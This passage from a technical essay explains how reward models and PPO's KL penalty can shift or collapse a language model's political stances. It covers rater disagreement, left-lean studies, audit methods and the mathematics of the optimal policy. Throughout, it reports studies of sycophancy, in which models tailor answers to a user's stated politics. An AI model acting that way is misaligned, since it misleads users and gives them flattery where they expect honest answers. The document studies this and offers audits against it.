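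Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which removes even more information. In the immigration example, the 35% would disappear from the data and all three comparisons would look unanimous. Nothing in the data would then limit the gaps between scores, because the loss would keep falling as the gaps grew. Keeping every label avoids this in theory, but may not be enough in practice. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models gave disputed pairs score differences similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed, even when trained on all the labels.

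### Rewards for hedging and for agreeing with the user

A stance can also score well because it happens to occur alongside politeness or another quality that raters like. PPO will then make that stance more common as long as the two also occur together in the policy's own responses.

Hedging would favor the neutral stance, but reward models seem to differ in how they score hedged answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes, such as whether a Muslim or a Christian suspect planted a bomb. Two OpenAssistant models tended to score the answer that the culprit was unknown highest, while Beaver never did. "Unknown" is the correct answer to many of these questions, so the results are only indirect evidence of how reward models score hedging on political questions.

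Agreement with the user matters more, because the opinion it favors depends on the user's view. Sycophancy is the tendency to side with a user's view even when the facts or good judgment support a different one. A reward model that favors sycophancy scores pro-immigration responses higher when the user supports immigration and lower when the user opposes it. A test that uses only neutral questions could miss this.

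Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) looked for the same preference in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question. The responses that agreed had a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the corresponding SFT model.

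More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement in human data is weak on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses from three datasets for how far they validated the user's claims. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers annotators in five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as correct factual claims.

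On contested moral and interpersonal claims, the category closest to political opinions, the difference was larger, at 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in HH-RLHF and 3.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, since people may favor their own views. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts, fits that conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

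Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using judges whose grading instructions either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the instructions emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

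Finished models adapt to the user's politics much more than you might expect from these figures. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on 500 of the most partisan questions from Pew surveys. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the study's main measure, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward shift, though this may partly be because the models had little room to move further left.

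Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer a user would want to hear if the user had given no identity. The models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. Some of the left lean in standard tests may therefore be sycophancy toward an imagined researcher, although a model's account of what the user wants may not reflect how it produces its answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that the user's stated ideology affected answers more than any other biographical detail in every model analyzed. Neither study isolates the reward model's contribution, since other parts of training could also teach a model to adapt to its users.

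### A left lean in reward models

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues ran an early test of whether reward models lean toward one political side. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three open reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, but these also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

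Fulay's team then trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each of four datasets, which covered scientific facts, facts about entities in Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by language models. They had removed the few political examples they could find, yet left-leaning statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

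The lean varied widely by topic. Each number in the table is the sum of the overall effect and the topic's own effect in the researchers' regressions. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
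| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns come from different reward models with different score scales, so the numbers are only comparable within a column.

The lean might have come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, a reward model might learn to penalize negation. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that used only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, but no clear match on the other three datasets. They did not determine the cause.

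Elle's later study compared reward models' scores for the answers to 493 Pew survey questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The closest matches were Southerners and people with less formal education, groups that a left-leaning model would not usually match. UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model appear in both studies, so the choice of reward models can't fully explain the difference from Fulay's result. The studies also used different measures. Elle converted the scores into a distribution over the answers, and if a reward model's scores are nearly equal, that distribution will best match the group with the most evenly spread opinions. Elle's result is therefore not a failed replication of Fulay's, but it does show that a reward model's apparent politics can depend on the test.

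### What a reward model inherits

Developers build reward models from existing language models, so a reward model could lean toward certain opinions before it is trained on any preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each version, they took words from lists that psychologists had compiled and ranked them by reward model score. Some words related to agency (individual goals and achievement), such as "success" and "freedom", and others to communion (relationships with other people), such as "love" and "family".

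When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

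Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained. They also compared instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and in all 21 pairings "Freedom" was relatively more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was.

To rule out differences in preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 steps, and then stayed about the same. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma.

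There were two exceptions. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the Llama-based ones after 106,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

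Agency and communion do not correspond to left and right, and a one-word answer is very different from an argument about immigration. But inheritance could explain Fulay's puzzling result. All 12 truthfulness models came from the Pythia family, so they may have inherited a political lean that training on facts did not remove. Repeating the experiment with several model families would test this.

### Does honesty training lead to a left lean?

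Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, offers a different explanation, arguing that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are also progressive concerns. Developers' guidelines contain little about loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. Honesty means following the evidence, and Hagendorff argues that the right more often rejects expert consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines. To link these aims to left-wing politics, he cites research in which liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and in which inequality is lower and public health better under left-led governments. In his view, calling the lean a "bias" undermines alignment, and neutrality would mean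 indifference to harm.

The argument is partly convincing on topics where developers' definition of harm already favors one side. A rule against demeaning gay people will lower the score of some arguments against gay rights. But the argument is much weaker as a claim about politics in general. Averages across voters or governments don't show whether an argument for lower immigration is false or harmful. Honesty requires a model to acknowledge that humans are warming the climate, but doesn't determine how high a carbon tax should be. Both sides of the abortion debate argue that their position prevents harm.

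Hagendorff cites Fulay's truthfulness experiment and suggests that scientific consensus on issues like climate and public health explains the result. The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The left lean was much smaller on climate change than on labor unions, where there is no comparable consensus, and right-leaning statements scored higher on healthcare and the death penalty.

He also attributes the lean mainly to post-training. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations were mostly left-leaning too, though usually less so than those of chatbots. Christian's results also cast doubt on the claim of inevitability, because reward models trained on the same preferences can end up with different values. The Gemma-based models ranked words for care higher than the Llama-based ones did, but they also ranked words for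 loyalty and sanctity higher, which doesn't match the division Hagendorff describes.

A more defensible claim is that particular guidelines, data and starting models can produce a left lean. Developers can then investigate which of these is responsible and decide whether to change it.

### An audit to run before PPO

An audit centers on a set of matched responses. Fulay's statement pairs are a good starting point, but in PPO the reward model scores responses to prompts, so each pair should become two answers to the same question. Adding a balanced answer tests whether the reward model favors hedging. The questions should vary in wording and direction, because a reward model may be as sensitive to framing as GPT-3.5 was on government assistance in *Only a Little to the Left* (2025).

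Subtracting the opposing answer's score from the supporting answer's score in each pair, then averaging the differences by topic, gives an estimate of which side the reward model favors. If 200 pairs on immigration have an average difference of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.09 to 0.51. The whole interval is above zero, so the reward model probably favors the supporting side.

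The next step is to control for length and tone, with a regression across the pairs:

score difference = a + b × (difference in length) + c × (difference in tone)

Here a is the gap that would remain between answers of equal length and tone. A classifier for politeness or certainty could measure tone. If the supporting answers are 40 words longer on average and each extra word adds 0.004 to the score, length accounts for 0.16 of the gap. If tone doesn't differ, a is 0.14, with an interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.35, which includes zero. A simple model of word sequences, like the one Fulay's team used, can help detect other effects of wording.

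A score gap between stances can shift opinions even if it comes from response length, because PPO acts on the whole score. The audit should therefore also sample responses from the SFT model, classify their stances and compare the average scores without controls. The gap measured with controls helps to identify the cause.

Repeating the questions with a user who supports immigration and one who opposes it can reveal sycophancy. If the supporting answers score 0.5 higher than the opposing ones with the first user and 0.3 lower with the second, the average, 0.1, is the lean toward supporting immigration. Half the difference between the two figures, 0.4, is the effect of agreeing with the user, which neutral questions would not have revealed.

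To check the preference data, developers can classify the stances of the chosen and rejected responses and compare them. They can also keep each rater's labels so that they can compare groups of raters. If nobody recorded who the raters were, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues can still reveal disagreement. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each response. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that differences between responses explain. It was 0.89 for data on helpfulness and 0.77 for data on harmlessness, but fell to 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. An unusually low r² on political prompts would suggest that raters disagree in ways a single score doesn't show.

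If a gap remains unexplained, the developer can train a second reward model on the same data, starting with a model from a different family. A large change in the gap would suggest that the starting model is one source of it. Christian's team did this with models of two to three billion parameters, so a developer can run a small version of the test even if the final reward model is much larger.

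## Calculating how far a reward difference can move opinions

Suppose an audit finds that responses on one side of a question score 0.1 higher than responses on the other. PPO's objective has an exact solution, so we can use this gap, β and the SFT model's starting shares to calculate the stance distribution that training would reach if it ran to completion. A real run may stop well short of that, and we can calculate part of the reason.

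### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and π_ref(y) for the reference model's. PPO tries to maximize the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

r(y) − β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of the standard proof. It starts by defining a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

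where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

At the optimum, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, just as it doesn't change the reward model's loss. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

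### The log-odds rule

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their analysis on this ratio. If all responses with stance A score r_A and all those with stance B score r_B, we can add up the responses within each stance and get the same rule for stances:

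ln( P*(A) / P*(B) ) = ln( P_ref(A) / P_ref(B) ) + (r_A − r_B) / β

The log-odds between two stances move by the reward difference divided by β. Suppose the SFT model takes stance A in 30% of its responses and stance B in 70%, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. The odds of A start at 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43.

| β | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Odds of A at the optimum | Share of A at the optimum |
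|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 | 3.17 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 148 | 63.6 | 98% |

The shift stops when the penalty cancels the reward gap between A and B. With β at 0.05, once the log-odds have moved by 1, the penalty on A exceeds the penalty on B by 0.05, which is half the gap. Once they have moved by 2, the two stances have the same net reward, and the policy gains nothing by moving further.

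Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to people choosing A over B 52.5% of the time, so the raters behind it may be almost evenly split. GX-Chen and colleagues also give the value of β at which two responses become equally likely, which for these two stances is 0.1 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.118. At any lower β, the stance that started in the minority ends up in the majority.

For the same reason, small errors in the measured gap greatly change the calculated final share. The invented audit in the previous section estimated a gap of 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.51. For a stance that starts at 30%, that interval gives a final share between 40% and 85% when β is 0.2, and between 72% and more than 99.9% when β is 0.05.

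The rule applies to each prompt separately, so the result for a whole topic depends on how the starting shares vary between prompts. If the SFT model supports immigration in half its answers to every question, a reward gap of 0.1 with β at 0.05 raises support from 50% to 88%. If it instead gives 5% support on half the questions and 95% on the rest, the average also starts at 50%, but the same gap raises it only to 64%. The rule also predicts strong sycophancy in the earlier audit example, where answers supporting immigration scored 0.5 higher than opposing answers when the user supported it and 0.3 lower when the user opposed it. Starting from 50% with β at 0.05, the optimal policy supports immigration in more than 99.9% of its answers to the first user and 0.2% of its answers to the second.

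### When scores vary within a stance

Real responses on the same side get different scores, so we need the general version of the rule:

P*(A) / P*(B) = P_ref(A) / P_ref(B) × (average of exp(r/β) over A) / (average of exp(r/β) over B)

Both averages are over the reference model's responses. Shapira and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for sycophancy and note that a few responses with very high scores can reverse the direction of the shift.

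Suppose 30% of a model's responses initially take stance A, and all of them score 0.1. The rest take stance B. Of these, 95% score 0, and 5% are exceptionally well written and score 0.5. A has the higher average score, 0.1 against 0.025. With β at 0.2, the averages of exp(r/β) are 1.65 for A and 1.56 for B, and A's share rises to 31%. With β at 0.05, the averages are 7.4 and about 1,100. A's share then falls to 0.3%, because the policy has learned to write the exceptional responses almost every time, and they all take stance B.

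An audit that reports only average scores would predict the wrong direction here. Average scores are a safe guide only when optimization is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the differences in score. In that case the change in A's share is roughly

p × (1 − p) × (r_A − r_B) / β

where p is the starting share and r_A and r_B are now averages. For the original example with β at 0.2, this gives 10.5 percentage points, close to the exact 11.4. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks toward zero at either end. A stance that starts at 2% would gain only about one point from the same gap.

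When β is small, rare high-scoring responses dominate the calculation, and a small sample can easily miss them. A sample of 50 responses contains none of them about 8% of the time if they make up 5% of a stance's responses, and about 60% of the time if they make up 1%.

### Equal rewards keep the original ratio

If two stances get the same reward, the second term in the log-odds rule is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum equals the reference model's ratio for any value of β. A reward model that scores both sides equally therefore preserves any lean from supervised fine-tuning.

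The gap between two opinions can widen in percentage points even when their ratio stays the same. Suppose the SFT model supports immigration in 20% of its responses, opposes it in 10% and stays neutral in 70%. The reward model scores support and opposition equally, but scores neutral responses 0.1 lower. With β at 0.05, the optimal shares are 51% support, 25% oppose and 24% neutral. Support still outnumbers opposition two to one, but its lead has grown from 10 points to 25.

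### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a standard method that approximates a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence.

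In the example with β at 0.05, the prior odds are 3 to 7 and the evidence favors A by 7.4 to 1. Raters prefer A only 52.5% of the time, which is odds of 1.105 to 1. Dividing the reward difference by β raises those odds to the power of 1/β, or 20. This counts one mild preference as 20 independent observations that favor A. The result is evidence only in a formal sense, because a high score for an argument about immigration is no reason to think that the argument is right.

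Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. They also value the reading for separating two kinds of failure: the reward and the prior may define a bad target, or training may fail to reach it. They concede that their account offers little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why average reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

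### Preference collapse

Common values of β make the optimal policy extreme. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. They show that when raters compare two responses, the optimal probability of each is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. If 80% prefer one response and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the preferred one 99.9999% of the time. The same result holds for DPO.

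Comparisons from the three groups of raters in the previous section led to scores of 0.76 for the balanced response, 0.48 for the response against immigration cuts and 0 for the one for cuts. If the SFT model writes all three equally often and β is 0.05, the optimal policy produces the balanced response 99.6% of the time. It produces the response for cuts about once in four million responses, although 35% of the raters liked that response best.

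Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" and emphasize a different cause, the reference model. Even with β at 1, where the reward gap is not exaggerated, the policy reproduces the reward model's preferences only if the reference model gives the responses equal probability. If the reference model almost never writes a response, the policy will almost never write it either. In the paper's experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one response in a sampled pair nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

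That finding is weaker evidence about opinions than it may appear. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the preceding text, so two texts of different lengths can differ enormously in probability even if they express the same view. A vast number of texts can express the same stance, and the reference model can give two stances equal total probability while giving very different probabilities to the two responses in nearly every pair.

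To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term they call a preference matching regularizer:

maximize the average of r(y) − ln π(y)

With β set to 1 and no reference model, the derivation at the start of this section gives an optimum proportional to exp(r). Between two responses, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so a 52.5% preference leads to a 52.5% share. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, no other regularizer has this property.

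In practice, the plain version made OPT-1.3B's output unnatural, raising its perplexity to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and without the reference model nothing rules them out. The researchers therefore applied the matching term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

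They trained this conditional version with PPO and measured how far each policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's preferences. The divergence was 29% lower for Llama-2-7B (1.57 instead of 2.23) and 41% lower for OPT-1.3B (0.68 instead of 1.16). But for Llama, the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6.

Even perfect matching would not make a policy's opinions representative. For the three groups of raters, it would give 45% balanced responses, 34% against cuts and 21% for cuts, while the raters' first choices are 25% balanced, 40% against and 35% for. The method matches the reward model, which has already merged the groups into one set of scores. It also matches responses rather than stances, so a stance that people can express in more ways gets a larger total share.

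Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into one term that rewards variety and another that keeps the policy near the reference model, each with its own coefficient. In their experiments, quality fell when they raised the variety coefficient enough for the model to express opinions in proportion to how common they are. They suggest that some exaggeration of the majority's view can help, because part of the disagreement among raters is random error. This argument is reasonable for questions with a right answer, but much weaker for immigration, where people often disagree because they have different values.

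### Does the objective or the training process reduce diversity?

The loss of diversity depends more on β and the size of the reward differences relative to the reference probabilities than on the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty. People often blame the direction because it has a reputation for concentrating on a single peak, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing it doesn't by itself solve the problem. With β at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two responses with equal reference probabilities more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. A policy that collapses onto one answer may therefore be the correct solution to the training objective. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for training with verifiable rewards: no fixed KL penalty prevents concentration on one strategy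 once the reward gap is large enough compared with β.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, instead attribute collapse to the way training proceeds. Each outcome's update is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, so a common outcome gains probability faster than a rare one with the same reward. They conclude that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. But if every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the expected update is zero. Their argument needs at least one outcome with a lower reward, so that the better outcomes have positive advantages.

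Neutral responses could be that worse outcome. In the earlier example, support started at 20%, opposition at 10% and neutral at 70%, with neutral scoring lower. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, without a KL penalty, support reaches 75% and opposition 15% by the time neutral has fallen to 10%. The ratio of support to opposition grows from 2:1 to about 5:1, even though both sides receive the same reward. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward 2:1, but a run that stops early may not reach it.

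Experiments on small problems, none involving political opinions, support this role for the penalty. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny transformer to find paths through a graph. Without a penalty, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training set. A KL penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy somewhat. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, and it kept both with every KL penalty above zero. So the penalty can preserve the balance between stances that score the same, but a small β does little to preserve a stance that scores lower.

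### Why a real run may stop far short

PPO learns about a stance only when the policy samples it, so a stance that is never sampled cannot directly become more likely, however highly the reward model would have scored it. If the SFT model takes a stance 2% of the time, a batch of 64 responses to the question contains about 1.3 examples of it on average, and 27% of such batches contain none.

An idealized model shows how much this slows the shift. Suppose the policy has just two stances, each with an adjustable number called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Stance A has probability p and scores Δ higher than B. Under plain gradient ascent on the average reward:

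- A's advantage is (1 − p)Δ and B's is −pΔ
- each logit changes at a rate equal to the stance's probability times its advantage, so A's rises at p(1 − p)Δ and B's falls at the same rate
- the log-odds, which are the difference between the logits, rise at 2p(1 − p)Δ
- a small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so p itself rises at 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

The probability changes at a rate of 0.125Δ when it is at 50% and 0.00077Δ when it is at 2%, which is about 163 times slower. At 2%, the log-odds change about 13 times more slowly, and converting them into probabilities with softmax slows the change by another factor of about 13. Going from 2% to 50% would take about 16 times as long as going from 30% to 50%. This calculation leaves out the KL penalty, which slows the shift further as the policy approaches its optimum.

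With three or more options, a bad starting policy can slow learning even more. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a simulation with three actions. When the best action started at 5% and another at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first drifted toward a worse action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

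PPO differs from plain gradient ascent in ways that narrow the gap. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If the batch contained only this question, that would reduce the ratio from 163 to about 46. Adam, the usual optimizer, also rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. If training included only this question and had no sampling noise, that could equalize the speed at which the log-odds change and leave a ratio of about 13.

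The rescaling helps much less in actual batches, which mix many prompts. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero when the policy's responses to it all score nearly the same, even if much better responses exist. The result also holds for PPO. Adam normalizes the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little spread in its scores still contributes little compared with the others. Three of the seven text-generation datasets in the paper's benchmark contained many such prompts, and reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on them.

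The speed of a shift therefore depends on the SFT model as well as the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one starting policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so the first policy learns quickly and the second slowly. If supervised fine-tuning has left a model neutral in 99% of its answers on abortion, PPO may barely move it in a run that would substantially shift a model with more varied answers.

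The factor of 163 does not predict how far a language model's stance will move, because that stance depends on many tokens and billions of shared parameters. The conclusion that rare stances tend to move slowly at first is more reliable. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train models to convergence, so policies usually stay close to where they started. The measured shift can therefore be only a few percentage points even when the calculated optimum is 98%.

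### Prompts that were never in training

The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, as if the policy could change its answers to one without affecting any other. In a neural network, all prompts share the same parameters. Huang and colleagues give a first-order approximation for how an update on one response affects another:

change in ln π(other response) ≈ η × A × (g_other · g_trained)

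Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the trained response, and each g is the gradient of a response's log-probability, the list of how sensitive that log-probability is to each parameter. The dot product is positive if the same parameter changes make both responses more likely. Huang and colleagues compare responses to the same prompt, but the approximation also works for responses to different prompts.

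Suppose PPO rewards an argument against immigration cuts, with η × A equal to 0.001. The training prompts include nothing about refugees, so the reward model never scores an answer about them. If the dot product of the argument's log-probability gradient is 20 with that of an answer in favor of admitting more refugees and −5 with that of an answer against, the update raises the log-odds of the first answer over the second by 0.025. Eighty similar updates would raise them by 2, which would increase the first answer's probability from 30% to 76% if these were the only two options.

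How strongly political answers are linked in this way has to be measured. Huang and colleagues measured the dot products for correct solutions to mathematics problems by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Links between solutions that used the same method were much more positive than links between solutions that used different methods, which were weak or negative. If the same pattern holds for arguments, training on one topic would mostly affect answers that rely on similar reasoning or language, and the resulting shifts in opinion might not follow party lines. For example, a reward for compassionate replies to people in distress could raise support for refugees without affecting views on taxation.

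The KL penalty does not directly limit opinion shifts on topics absent from the training prompts, because PPO calculates it only on responses to those prompts. Developers can therefore see a low KL value in the training log while opinions on other topics shift, so the before-and-after test needs questions on those topics too.

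## Setting the KL penalty and knowing what it limits

Developers set β mainly to keep the policy's text coherent and the reward model's scores reliable. A β that achieves both can still let the policy switch sides on a topic, because that adds much less KL divergence than ordinary changes in wording.

### How PPO calculates the penalty

PPO calculates the KL penalty by adding up the log-ratios of individual tokens. Suppose a response begins "No, because". The policy assigns these three tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.12, and the reference model assigns them 0.20, 0.90 and 0.15. The log-ratios are 0.41, 0 and −0.22, and their sum is about 0.18. With β at 0.05, the penalty for this opening lowers the reward by 0.009.

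The per-token log-ratios of a complete response add up to the log-ratio of the whole response. The KL divergence is the average of that total over the policy's responses, and a single response can be far from the average. For example, if a policy goes from taking stance A in 30% of responses to 90%, with stance B in the rest, and changes in no other way, every A response has a log-ratio of ln(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.10 and every B response has a log-ratio of ln(0.1 / 0.7) = −1.95. The average is 0.79 nats, but no single response has that value, and one in ten has a negative log-ratio.

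Another common estimator, u − 1 − ln u, is never negative. Here u is the reference model's probability for the response divided by the policy's. In the same example, it gives 0.43 for an A response and 4.05 for a B response, and the average is again 0.79. Two estimators with the same average can still train a policy differently. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) cites earlier work in which several common estimators produced biased gradients.

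Rare responses with extreme log-ratios can destabilize training, so some implementations clip the log-ratio. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces sampling noise but adds an error that more data does not remove. With a limit of 5 and β at 0.05, a response with a log-ratio of 12 receives a penalty of 0.25 units of reward instead of 0.60, and the penalty does not grow if the response becomes even more probable.

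### Fixed and adaptive β

The simplest choice is to keep β constant. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β:

error = clip( (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

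If the target is 8 nats and the measured value is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The clip function cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes 35 such adjustments, so the policy can stay above the target for some time.

Later controllers react to more than the current error. The one in *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, also responds to the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, and aims to keep token-level KL between 0.10 and 0.20. Controllers can disrupt a run. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO used an adaptive controller with β starting at 0.05. Its reward began to fall partway through because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a high reward at a much higher KL.

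A controller is a problem for opinions because it responds only to total KL. If changes in wording use less KL than the target allows, the controller lowers β, which also raises the optimal shift in stance. In the earlier example of a stance that starts at 30%, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.02 raised the optimal share from 76% to 98%. A developer who uses a controller doesn't know in advance which of these shares the run will move toward.

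### What a change of stance costs

The KL divergence of a policy's responses splits exactly into two parts:

total KL = KL between the stance distributions + average KL within each stance

The policy's own stance shares weight the average in the second part. That part is zero if the responses within each stance keep their relative probabilities, so that an argument which was three times as common as another on the same side still is. It can never be negative. The first part is therefore the least that any change of stance can cost. For a stance that goes from share p to share q, with one alternative, it is

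q × ln( q / p ) + (1 − q) × ln( (1 − q) / (1 − p) )

For a move from 30% to 90%, this gives 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.79 nats, after rounding. At a β of 0.05, the penalty is 0.04 units of reward.

| Change in a stance's share | Minimum KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 30% to 90% | 0.79 | 0.040 |
| 30% to 100% | 1.20 | 0.060 |
| 2% to 50% | 1.27 | 0.064 |
| 2% to 90% | 3.20 | 0.160 |

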